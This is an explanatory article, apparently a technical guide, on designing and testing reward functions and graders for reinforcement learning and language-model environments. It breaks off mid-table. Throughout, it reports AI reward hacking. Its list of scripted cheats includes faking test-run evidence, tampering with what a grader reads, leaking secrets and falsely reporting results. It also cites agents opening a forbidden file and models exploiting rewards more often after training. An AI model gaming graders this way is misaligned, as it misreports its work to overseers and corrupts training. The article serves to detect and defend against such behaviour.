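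The starting state matters because shaping subtracts its potential from the return. Suppose episode A starts in a state with potential 10 and returns 6, while episode B starts in a state with potential 2 and returns 5. After shaping, A returns −4 and B returns 3, so B now ranks above A.

In tasks that end, adding a constant to the reward at each step can change the ranking, and shaping needs a potential of zero at every ending to preserve it. If the designer adds 1 point per step to the final driving reward, the direct trip gains 10 points and the parked car gains 30. This puts five of the 14 pairs in the wrong order, and TAC drops from 1 to 0.29. The drop is a correct warning, because the change makes parking more rewarding than driving.

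*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* compares average rewards per step instead of returns because its clips differ in length. Its system uses TAC to discard poorly aligned rewards before training, which saves a lot of computing because the game's standard agent takes about ten days to train. Averages suit long races that resemble a task without an end, but they can hide important differences between episodes in a task that ends. With a reward of −1 per step, for example, the shortest route through a grid and 100 steps of wandering both average −1.

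### How many episodes to rank

A person can rank only a limited number of episodes, so Muslimani and colleagues tested small sets in Hungry Thirsty, using the task metric in place of a human ranking. They calculated the TAC of 54 reward functions on a small set of episodes and again on 1,200, then used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the two sets of scores ordered the reward functions.

| Episodes in the small set | Average agreement with the scores from 1,200 |
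|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

Twelve episodes gave a good approximation, although the results varied between samples. All the episodes came from partly trained agents, with equal numbers from agents that did badly, moderately and well. The result shows that a small sample can represent a larger one of the same kind, but both could miss a rare exploit, which a designer may have to script.

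### Does TAC help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. All participants saw a ranking of 12 episodes, which the instructions attributed to a domain expert. In one condition, they saw only this ranking and the two reward functions. In another they also saw each function's TAC, and in a third they also saw the TAC and a plot comparing the two rankings.

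The researchers counted a choice as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better on the task metric. They averaged over three learning algorithms and many settings, so the result wouldn't depend on a single learner.

| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, TAC and plot | 95% | 1.83 |

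Without TAC, 55% of participants did no better than guessing. They also took about twice as long as with TAC alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the times didn't include producing a ranking. Three participants made perfect choices without any help.

The improvement was large, but the conditions favoured TAC. The expert's ranking came from the task metric, which the researchers also used to judge the choices. The rewards in most pairs also differed greatly in quality. In 11 of the 12, agents trained on the worse reward scored below 2 on the task metric, while agents trained on the better one scored between about 30 and 52. A real expert's ranking would probably be less consistent, and a designer often has to choose between rewards that are closer in quality.

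### Does TAC help people write one?

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task in a study at Sony AI, in which another 11 practitioners chose all eight weights of the Lunar Lander reward. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15.

After each change to the weights, every participant saw the new returns for both clips in each pair. Six participants also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they touched down on the landing pad.

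The average success rate was 0.63 for the group with TAC and 0.20 for the group without it. Participants with TAC also reported a lower workload (2.8 compared with 4.1), but they still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the other group.

| Group | TAC of final reward | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| Without TAC | 0.24 | 0% |
| Without TAC | 0.41 | 0% |
| Without TAC | 0.61 | 0% |
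| Without TAC | 0.64 | 99% |
| Without TAC | 0.68 | 0% |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0% |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 100% |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 17% |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 60% |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 100% |
| With TAC | 0.81 | 99% |

All of the successes in the group without TAC came from one person. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.042 in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The study is therefore encouraging but weak evidence that TAC helps people write better rewards.

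A higher TAC didn't always mean a better lander. One reward had a TAC of 0.68 but produced no successful landings, while another had a TAC of 0.62 and produced perfect landings. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, 1 for leg contact and −1 per unit of distance from the pad. Their tilt and speed weights differed, but the difference in fuel penalties may be more important. The second reward had no fuel penalty, while the first subtracted 0.1 points for every step with an engine on, so 200 such steps lost twice as many points as a safe landing gained.

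A reward can also rank behaviour well but be hard to learn from. The participant whose reward had a TAC of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. This sparse reward led to a success rate of only 17%.

Both studies used episodes from trained agents. Their results support comparing reward functions on a small ranked set of episodes, but neither study tested how well handcrafted episodes would work for this.

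### Fitting the weights automatically

A program can also choose the weights that best match the verdicts. It can't easily do this by following the slope of TAC, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves every pair in the same order and the score unchanged. The Sony AI researchers therefore introduced Soft-TAC, a smooth approximation:

$$\text{Soft-TAC} = \text{average of } y \tanh\!\big(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\big)$$

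Here y is 1 if the person prefers the first episode and −1 if the person prefers the second. Tanh turns the difference in returns into a number between −1 and 1, and α controls how sharply. With α = 1, a correctly ranked pair counts as 0.10 if its returns differ by 0.1 and as 0.995 if they differ by 3. As α grows, the average approaches the ordinary TAC for pairs without ties.

Pairs that the reward ranks very wrongly have little effect on Soft-TAC training, because tanh is almost flat there. This helps if the human verdicts on those pairs are mistakes. But in a small set of carefully checked episodes, a badly misranked crash is an error the designer needs to fix, so the designer should rerun the ordering tests on the fitted reward.

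On Lunar Lander, rewards fitted to the 148 verdicts with Soft-TAC led to a landing success of 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the standard method, cross-entropy. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The game's default reward led to a landing success of 1.00. In time trials in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, the average lap took 270.7 seconds with Soft-TAC and 277.7 with cross-entropy. The verdicts in that test came from recorded lap times, not from human judgement.

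*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method for choosing both the pairs of episodes to compare and the weights. It makes up the episodes as lists of outcomes, so it doesn't need clips from trained agents. Each verdict rules out some of the possible weights, as in the earlier driving example, and the program picks the next pair so that either verdict will rule out about half of the remaining weights. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. It also assumes that the verdicts are reliable, because one wrong verdict can rule out the correct weights.

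The same idea can find a person's indifference point. Suppose the acceptable crash rate is between one in ten trips and one in a million. If each question halves this range on a logarithmic scale, four questions locate the rate to within a factor of about two.

### Distances from a known reward

A designer who already has a trusted reward may want to know whether another one is equivalent, perhaps because the other is faster to compute or easier to learn from. Subtracting one reward from the other at each step doesn't show whether they rank policies the same way. Doubling a large reward changes its values a lot but leaves the ranking the same, while negating a tiny reward barely changes its values but reverses the ranking.

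*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids this problem. EPIC first puts each reward into a standard form:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are randomly drawn states and actions, and E is the average over them. These averages cancel any potential-based shaping. EPIC then converts the correlation ρ between the two standard forms into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for a reward and its negative.

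EPIC draws states independently, so it includes impossible moves, such as a car jumping across a city. A later distance, DARD, uses the simulator's dynamics to focus on more realistic moves. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) define a family of distances that are 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. They prove that a small STARC distance guarantees low regret, so an agent can lose little true return by optimising the other reward, and that low worst-case regret implies a small distance.

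They compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments.

| Measure | Compares the reward with | Requires | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | A known true reward | Reward values for most moves, including impossible ones | 0.778 |
| DARD | A known true reward | Reward values and the environment's dynamics | 0.782 |
| STARC | A known true reward | Estimates of future return under some policy | 0.856 |
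| TAC | Human verdicts | A set of ranked episodes | Not tested |

STARC did best, but its estimates can be noisy in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm task, the distance between a reward and a shaped version of it should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance between the reward and its negative was 1.71, so the two distances were still in the right order.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, explain why the data for comparing reward functions is often incomplete. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable moves between states, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when many of the rewards they need are missing. STARC's estimates of future return can take about as much computation as training a policy.

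Computing any of the three distances also requires the true reward, which someone designing a reward for a new task doesn't have. The distances are useful for checking a rewritten or learned version of a trusted reward, but for a first draft the designer has to rely on human verdicts.

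## Testing graders with honest solutions and scripted cheats

A grader for a language-model environment often gives a single score of 1 or 0 at the end of the episode. The designer can therefore specify the exact score each handcrafted episode must get, as well as how the episodes rank. An honest solution must get full reward, and a scripted cheat must get none. These tests check for false acceptance, where the grader rewards incorrect work, and false rejection, where it gives no reward for correct work.

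### Three ways to compute the reward

In coding environments, the grader usually runs tests on the final code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, works this way. Each problem has tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and others that should pass both before and after. The model sees none of these tests, and it succeeds only if its code passes all of them.

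Tests check a program only on the inputs somebody chose. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, mention ReLU, a function that returns 0 for every negative number. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns 0 will pass. They estimate that incomplete testing inflated scores on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, by 31 percentage points.

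Passing tests is also weak evidence that code is well designed. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, paid maintainers from three of the 12 SWE-bench Verified projects to review patches. The maintainers judged that many patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

In customer-service and office environments, the grader often compares the final database with a goal state. One example is τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. To check τ-bench's grader, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) replayed a recorded success, which scored 1. When one database entry was wrong, the score dropped to 0.

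This comparison does not cover what the agent read, the order of its actions or what it told the customer. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support environment built at Uber. When the reward depended only on the outcome, the agent misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the rewarded episodes and fabricated something in about 3.8% of episodes. The paper presents Uber's own platform and does not say how many episodes these figures cover. Its remedy is to check the agent's factual claims against the data its tools returned, and to count records before and after the episode to catch any the agent should not have created.

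For open-ended work, such as medical advice, the grader is often another language model with a marking scheme, called a rubric. The rubric lists criteria, each with a weight, and the model decides whether the answer meets each one. In a common version, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here w_j is the weight of criterion j, and V_j is 1 if the grader marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Criteria for harmful content have negative weights. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for recommending a dangerous dose. An answer that advises emergency care but recommends the dangerous dose scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125. If the grader fails to detect the dangerous dose, the same answer scores 5/8 = 0.625.

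A model with a rubric can judge qualities that are hard to test with code, but its verdicts can depend on irrelevant features such as answer length. If it reads only the agent's account of the work, it also cannot verify that the account is true.

### What environment builders do

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry, half by call and half in writing. Interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said checking a grader for reward hacking takes "many many iterations".

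One of their examples is a model that finds the fix for a bug in later versions of the same code repository. To guard against this, Epoch AI deletes all project history from after the issue was reported and blocks network access, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark.

When a task has a success rate of zero, builders also have to work out whether it is too hard for current models or impossible because of a mistake in the environment. One founder's answer is a blind solve, in which another person attempts the task without seeing the solution.

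*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines 125 command-line tasks that no model had solved honestly. Its evidence includes runs with the reference solution, with an empty solution, and with an agent that tried to cheat. Meta's ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program it can run but not read, applies a similar check to individual tests. Each test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy one, according to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*.

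Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part is maintaining quality while producing many tasks. Experts are fairly easy to find, but someone has to manage them and confirm that they checked their work. One lab researcher complained that many simulated websites are too buggy to be useful.

### The release gate

Ghosh turns these checks into a fixed procedure called a release gate. Before anyone uses a task for training, at least two honest solutions must score 1 and every scripted cheat must score 0. Ghosh released three tasks with four honest solutions and 40 scripted cheats between them. One task is a variant of another and shares its scripts.

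The two honest solutions for a task use different methods. For example, when the task is to replace a leaked credential, one solution uses the cloud provider's command-line tool and the other calls its web API from a Python program. A grader that accepted only one would be rewarding the method instead of the outcome.

Most of the cheats do the whole job honestly except for a single added violation, like the minimal pairs in the driving example. A cheat that also left the job unfinished would score 0 for that reason alone, even if the grader couldn't detect the violation.

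| Kind of cheat | Number of scripts |
|---|---|
| Reporting a result without evidence, or falsely | 8 |
| Faking the evidence of a test run | 6 |
| Changing or reading what the grader relies on | 6 |
| Copying or sending a secret somewhere it should not go | 5 |
| Using files or permissions that the task puts off limits | 5 |
| Making no clear claim, or claiming every outcome at once | 4 |
| Doing plausible work that is wrong | 4 |
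| Searching for the answer instead of doing the task | 2 |

Each script runs through the harness, the program that carries out a model's commands and records them. The gate therefore tests the recording as well as the scoring.

The reward is all-or-nothing, with one part for each requirement. The grader relies on the final state and a record that the agent cannot edit, never on the agent's own transcript. The record includes each command, each attempt to reach the network and each time anything opens a forbidden file. The grader detects forbidden actions by their effects, because an agent can write the same command in many ways.

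One task shows why the honest solutions matter as much as the cheats. The agent has to write code that sorts software version numbers, then report whether the tests pass. A correct program passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the other because the test data contain an error that the agent is not allowed to fix. An honest agent therefore has to report that the tests failed. A grader that only required all the visible tests to pass would reject this honest solution and accept a program that deliberately gave the wrong answer to match the faulty data.

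### Holes found after the first version

The first set of scripts was incomplete. Test episodes and deliberate attempts to break the graders turned up several more holes:

- A program could imitate a successful test run.
- Submitted code could look for the hidden test cases while the grader was checking it.
- A program could hard-code the answers for the visible data.
- A disguised copy of a secret got past the check for leaked secrets and scored 1.

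Ghosh fixed each hole, added a test for it and released a new version of the task. A revised task has to pass the whole gate again.

The test episodes also included honest work that the grader had scored 0. Ghosh fixed these errors and kept the episodes as tests, but does not say how many there were. Stricter rules against cheating tend to cause more errors of this kind. A test set of only cheats would not reveal them, because a grader that gave 0 to everything would pass all 40 cheat tests.

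In 127 further episodes on eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut that a grader rewarded. This is weak evidence about training, because nobody trained the model against these graders and training can involve far more episodes. Only one of the eight tasks is public. Ghosh also lists remaining gaps, such as claims in a report outside the lines the grader checks.

### A rule that the final state does not record

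Comparing final states can miss a forbidden action, as the task with the leaked key shows. The agent must create a new key, switch every program that uses the old key to the new one, and then cancel the old key. The instructions forbid opening a file that holds other services' secrets. Opening the file doesn't change the final state, so a grader can detect it only from a record of the agent's actions.

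Ghosh ran three Claude models eight times each on this task. A control version added a paragraph restating the rule at the point where agents tended to break it.

| Model | Opened the forbidden file | Opened it in the control version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| All | 11 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Ten of the 11 episodes failed only the check against opening the file. Without that check, all ten would have earned full reward, and training would have reinforced the search that opened the file.

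These agents opened the file while searching the whole project for leftover copies of the old key, often as a final check on their work, so they were probably not trying to cheat. Some kept the file's contents out of the search results, which suggests they read the rule as a ban on displaying the file. The extra paragraph said that a search counts as opening the file, even if the agent filters the results. This changed both the rule's position and its wording, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

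The samples are small. The overall drop from 11 to 0 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0001), and so is the drop for Haiku, but the drops for Sonnet and Opus are not statistically significant on their own. Ghosh's organisation, Cygnux Labs, offers commercial licences for 18 more tasks of this type, so it has an interest in showing that ordinary graders miss violations. The code, the three released tasks and the scores for each episode are public, so others can repeat the experiment.

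### When doing nothing passes

The simplest scripted cheat is an agent that does nothing, and some published benchmarks reward it. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks in τ-bench. It succeeded on 38% of them, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

The cause was a group of requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The database stays unchanged whether the agent correctly refuses or never responds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* found the same problem on a smaller scale in the shop tasks, where an agent that did nothing passed 5 of 115.

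Comparing databases cannot fix this, because the correct final state is the same as the starting state. The grader must check for the refusal itself, for example by requiring that the agent looked up the ticket and told the customer that the airline cannot change it. The scripted cheats should also include an agent that refuses every request, and it should fail the tasks where the customer is entitled to a change.

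The τ-bench grader gives the empty episode the same score every time, but *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that such consistency is not evidence that a score is correct. Ghosh runs the grader twice on every record to confirm that the scores match, which can reveal inconsistent scoring but not an incorrect rule.

False acceptance affects other benchmarks too. Zhu and colleagues report that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in how they judged the outcome, and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or requests that no agent could complete.

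### When correct work fails

SWE-bench Verified shows how hard false rejection is to eliminate, even with careful review. To create it, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and 500 problems were kept. Epoch AI later estimated that 5–10% of those 500 still contained errors.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

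| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But 59.4% of the 138 audited problems is about 82, or 16% of the full 500, which is already well above the earlier estimate. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

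In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a code change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

In training, tests like these can reward a model for remembering the original solution instead of for the ability to solve the task, and an equally good solution can get no reward. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

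Zhu and colleagues also cite a study which found that agents had passed the same benchmark's tests with incorrect patches on 5.2% of the problems. Stricter tests could reduce this error, but they will reject more correct work if they copy details of the reference solution.

A solution written from the bug description, without seeing the tests, can reveal this type of false rejection because the missing function name makes it fail immediately. The reference solution cannot reveal it, because the tests came from the same code change and fit it exactly. This is a good reason to have a different person write the second honest solution for the release gate.

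OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

### Does a grader have to be accurate?

Writing extra solutions and cheats takes time, and some evidence suggests that training can succeed with an inaccurate grader. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using a rubric for each question. They chose 12 language models from 52 candidates and compared them as graders.

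Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, served as reference judges. The researchers measured how often each of the 12 graders agreed with these judges about whether an answer met a criterion. The judges then scored the trained models on other questions.

The table shows some of the results on difficult medical questions for two trained Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters.

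| Grader used in training | Agreement with reference judges | Score of larger model | Score of smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The grader with 65% agreement did about as well as the one with 81%. Across all three subjects, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored an average of 1 point out of 100 lower than those trained with the best grader in each comparison. Gemma's grading cost 98.8% less than the reference judges'. A rule that selected an even cheaper grader saved 99.7%, but scores fell by 2.7 points on average and by 6.2 points on one set of medical questions.

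These results support using cheap graders, but they do not show that every cheap grader works. With LFM2, whose verdicts were close to random, training made the smaller model worse and shrank its answers to about one token (roughly one word). Qwen3 8B had a respectable 77% agreement, but every model trained with it also got worse. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. The larger model was graded by a copy of its own starting version, but the smaller models did just as badly, so self-grading cannot be the whole explanation.

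Small differences in the comparison may be due to chance, because the researchers chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results and did not repeat the training runs in a controlled way. They also did not train any model with a reference judge as its grader, so it is unclear whether a more accurate grader would have done better.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

A simple calculation shows why a model can learn from a grader that makes many mistakes. Suppose the model does a task correctly with probability p. The grader wrongly accepts a share a of the incorrect attempts and wrongly rejects a share b of the correct ones, at random. The expected reward is

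$$p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

The expected reward still rises with the success rate p as long as the error rates a and b add up to less than 1. With both error rates at 20%, a model that succeeds 30% of the time gets an average reward of 0.38, and one that succeeds 50% of the time gets 0.50. The difference shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, so training needs more attempts to detect it. Plesner and colleagues cite their earlier experiment on coding tasks, where random errors of up to 20% lowered the result by only about 1 point.

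Suppose another grader is right about every ordinary attempt but always accepts one cheat. If the cheat appears in one attempt in 1,000, the grader is 99.9% accurate. But the cheat gets a reward of 1 every time, while honest work that succeeds 30% of the time averages 0.3, so training makes the cheat more common and the grader's accuracy falls. A grader that errs at random on 20% of attempts is only 80% accurate at the start, but the model can't learn to exploit its errors.

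A designer learns little about a grader's exploitable errors by measuring its accuracy on a sample of existing answers, because the sample contains few examples of cheats the model has not learned yet. The designer can test for these errors directly by scripting cheats that the model might discover during training.

False rejection can also be systematic. The SWE-bench test that requires a certain function name rejects every correct solution without it, so averaging over more attempts does not remove the error. The model gets no reward for solving the problem without that name and may be rewarded for guessing it.

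Plesner and colleagues used real graders, whose mistakes were not purely random, and most of their trained models still improved. But these models were small and only wrote answers to questions, with no test files or databases to tamper with. The researchers did not test for reward hacking, though they cite other work in which trained models exploited the biases of a language-model grader.

One of their own observations could be a sign of this. On the legal and financial questions, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900, almost the maximum length. The longer answers may have contained more useful detail, or the graders may have rewarded length itself. The reference judges might also favor long answers, so their scores can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

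### Scripting tests for a rubric

Handcrafted answers could help separate these explanations. The designer could pad a good short answer without adding information. If the grader scores the padded version higher, it rewards length. Other scripted cheats could recommend every possible treatment or falsely claim to meet a criterion. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend measuring a language-model grader's accuracy and consistency in a pilot, and designing it to resist manipulation.

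Exact scores of 1 and 0 are often unrealistic with a rubric, because even a good answer may miss a minor criterion. The designer should instead check that each honest answer scores clearly above each cheat and that padding does not raise the score. The same grader may also give different verdicts on the same answer, so the designer should grade each answer several times and compare the averages. These runs should use the same grader settings as training, which may differ from those of a reference judge. Plesner and colleagues' training graders, for example, judged up to three criteria at once, while the reference judges took one at a time and reasoned for longer.

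## What only training reveals, and rewards written by language models

Handcrafted episodes, such as a crash or a faked test report, contain only behaviour that somebody imagined, so they can miss behaviour that a learning algorithm finds.

Pan and colleagues trained agents to play Riverraid, a game in which a plane flies along a river and shoots enemies. They rewarded the agents for staying alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. A designer could have scripted test episodes in which the plane crashes or shoots too much, but not one that exploits a bug they didn't know about.

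### A pilot run, step by step

A pilot run is a short training run that lets the agent look for such behaviour before the designer starts the full run. The driving reward from the earlier examples gives points for progress, small penalties for fuel and time, and a penalty of 50 for a crash. It ranked all 14 pairs of episodes correctly. Suppose the simulated town has a pedestrian square between the start and the goal, and the designer runs a pilot of 5,000 trips.

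The designer sorts the trips by return and watches the top ones. They have a return of 9.2, while the direct trip by road has a return of 8. In the replay, the car drives straight across the square, which takes four segments instead of ten:

$$10 - 0.4 - 0.4 = 9.2$$

If only one trip in 5,000 had crossed the square, a random sample of 20 would almost certainly have missed it, but sorting puts it first. Any episode that scores higher than the best honest script is either a better solution than the designer knew of or an exploit, and somebody has to watch it to find out which. The designer should watch some typical episodes too, because an exploit that scores slightly lower than honest work may be much easier to learn.

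The next check compares the return with the task metric, which here is the share of trips completed safely and lawfully. If the agent switches from the road to the square, the average return rises from 8 to 9.2 while the metric falls from 100% to 0%.

Checking whether proxy and true reward correlate within a batch of episodes is a less reliable way to detect reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 episodes for policies from the first 1% of training and for the policies with the highest proxy reward. It was lower for the trained policies but usually still high, even where reward hacking had occurred. Even when a policy has got worse overall, its better episodes can score well on both measures.

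The designer then scripts the trip across the square, labels it worse than staying parked, and adds it to the test set. The obvious fix is to penalize every step off the road. Since a car may have to leave the road to avoid a collision, the designer also scripts a direct trip with one such swerve.

| Episode, from best to worst | No penalty | 1 per step off the road | 5 per step | 50 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
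| Direct trip by road | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Direct trip with one swerve | 8 | 7 | 3 | −42 |
| Parked | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Across the square | 9.2 | 5.2 | −10.8 | −190.8 |
| Crash after nine segments | −42.8 | −42.8 | −42.8 | −42.8 |

With a penalty of 1, the trip by road returns more than the shortcut, but the shortcut still ranks above staying parked. With a penalty of 50, a swerve loses almost as much reward as the crash it avoids, and the trip across the square ranks below the crash. Only the penalty of 5 gives the right order. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each extra shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit. The same is true of a repair, so the designer reruns the whole set of episodes and does another pilot before scaling up.

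Some of the racing agents in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers added time spent off the course to their evaluation.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues at Apple (2026) automated a similar loop in *GRACE*. A language model writes reward code that should score expert behaviour above other behaviour. An agent trains on this reward for a limited number of steps, and the system adds the agent's new trajectories to the negative examples. On simulated walking robots, the system did this ten times and revised the reward only when it handled the new trajectories badly. Treating everything the agent does as a negative example saves human work, but some of those trajectories may be good once the agent has improved. A person who judges each new episode avoids labelling good trajectories as negative.

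### What a short run can miss

An exploit may appear only late in training. In another version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues gave too little weight to smooth movement. With more training, the true reward rose and then fell, so the problem would not have shown up in a short trial run. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models, where the proxy reward becomes a worse guide to quality as the model moves towards outputs unlike those used to build the proxy.

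Of the nine flawed rewards Pan and colleagues tested, four measured the right outcomes but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to a harmful drop in the true reward. Another four used the wrong measure for an outcome or left one out, and three of them led to a drop. The ninth measured traffic speed only near the merge and also led to a drop. Nine rewards are too few for a general rule, but these results suggest that what a reward measures needs closer checking than how it weights outcomes.

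Four of the five drops were sudden, so the trend in a pilot may not predict one. Pan and colleagues tried to tell problematic policies from acceptable ones automatically, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Guessing would score 50% on this test. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the COVID-19 task, and every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

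A language model may also exploit its reward more often after training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its reward in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further by reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The review cautions that this result comes from one model family on one benchmark. Still, a designer who tests an environment only on the starting model could badly underestimate how often the trained model will exploit the reward. The review recommends recording whether the model could inspect the tests, how many independent runs there were, what counted as an exploit and whether the behaviour persisted after the loophole was closed.

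A pilot run should therefore use an agent as capable as the final one, even if it trains for less time. The designer should also repeat the checks on saved copies of the policy throughout the full run.

### Held-out episodes

Adding each exploit to the test set makes the set more useful, but a designer can also overfit the reward to those tests. Suppose the designer had penalised entering the pedestrian square's map coordinates, rather than penalising driving off the road. The reward would pass every test, but the agent might cut through the nearest car park.

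A car park episode would reveal this if the designer had held it out until the reward seemed finished. Ideally, another person writes the held-out episodes, using different layouts. Once a held-out episode has led to a change to the reward, it is no longer independent evidence, so it joins the main set and a new one replaces it.

Passing a few held-out episodes is weak evidence that a reward is correct. A reward that misjudges a fifth of relevant episodes still has a 0.8³, or about 51%, chance of passing three drawn at random, and about an 11% chance of passing ten.

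Held-out episodes from the same source as the test set may also share its gaps. Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with written instructions. From only eight expert trajectories per task, GRACE produced reward code that perfectly separated expert states from other states, including in held-out trajectories. On most tasks, agents trained on this code did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But on OpenMatchingDoor, they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

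The negative examples for BabyAI came from an untrained agent, so they probably contained few near misses and no learned exploits. The reward for OpenMatchingDoor may have mishandled these cases, or it may have been correct but hard to learn from. Watching the trained agent could show which explanation is right, but held-out accuracy can't.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

A reward may also fail because the agent meets something that no test or pilot included. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they had in mind:

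$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, E[\,w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\,]\big)$$

Here w̃ is the list of weights the designer wrote, w* is the list of true weights, and M̃ is the environment used for design. φ(ξ) lists the totals for a trajectory ξ, such as the number of grass cells crossed, averaged over the trajectories the agent would take under w̃. A larger β means more trust in the designer. Bayes' rule then yields the probability of each possible w* given the written reward.

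In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The design environment contains only dirt, grass and targets, but the robot later encounters lava. A true reward that ignores lava and one that heavily penalises it would have led to the same behaviour during design, so the written reward fits both equally well. The robot can plan for the worst case. Suppose each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and lava might subtract either 0 or 100.

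| Route | If lava is harmless | If lava costs 100 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava, 4 steps | −4 | −104 | −104 |
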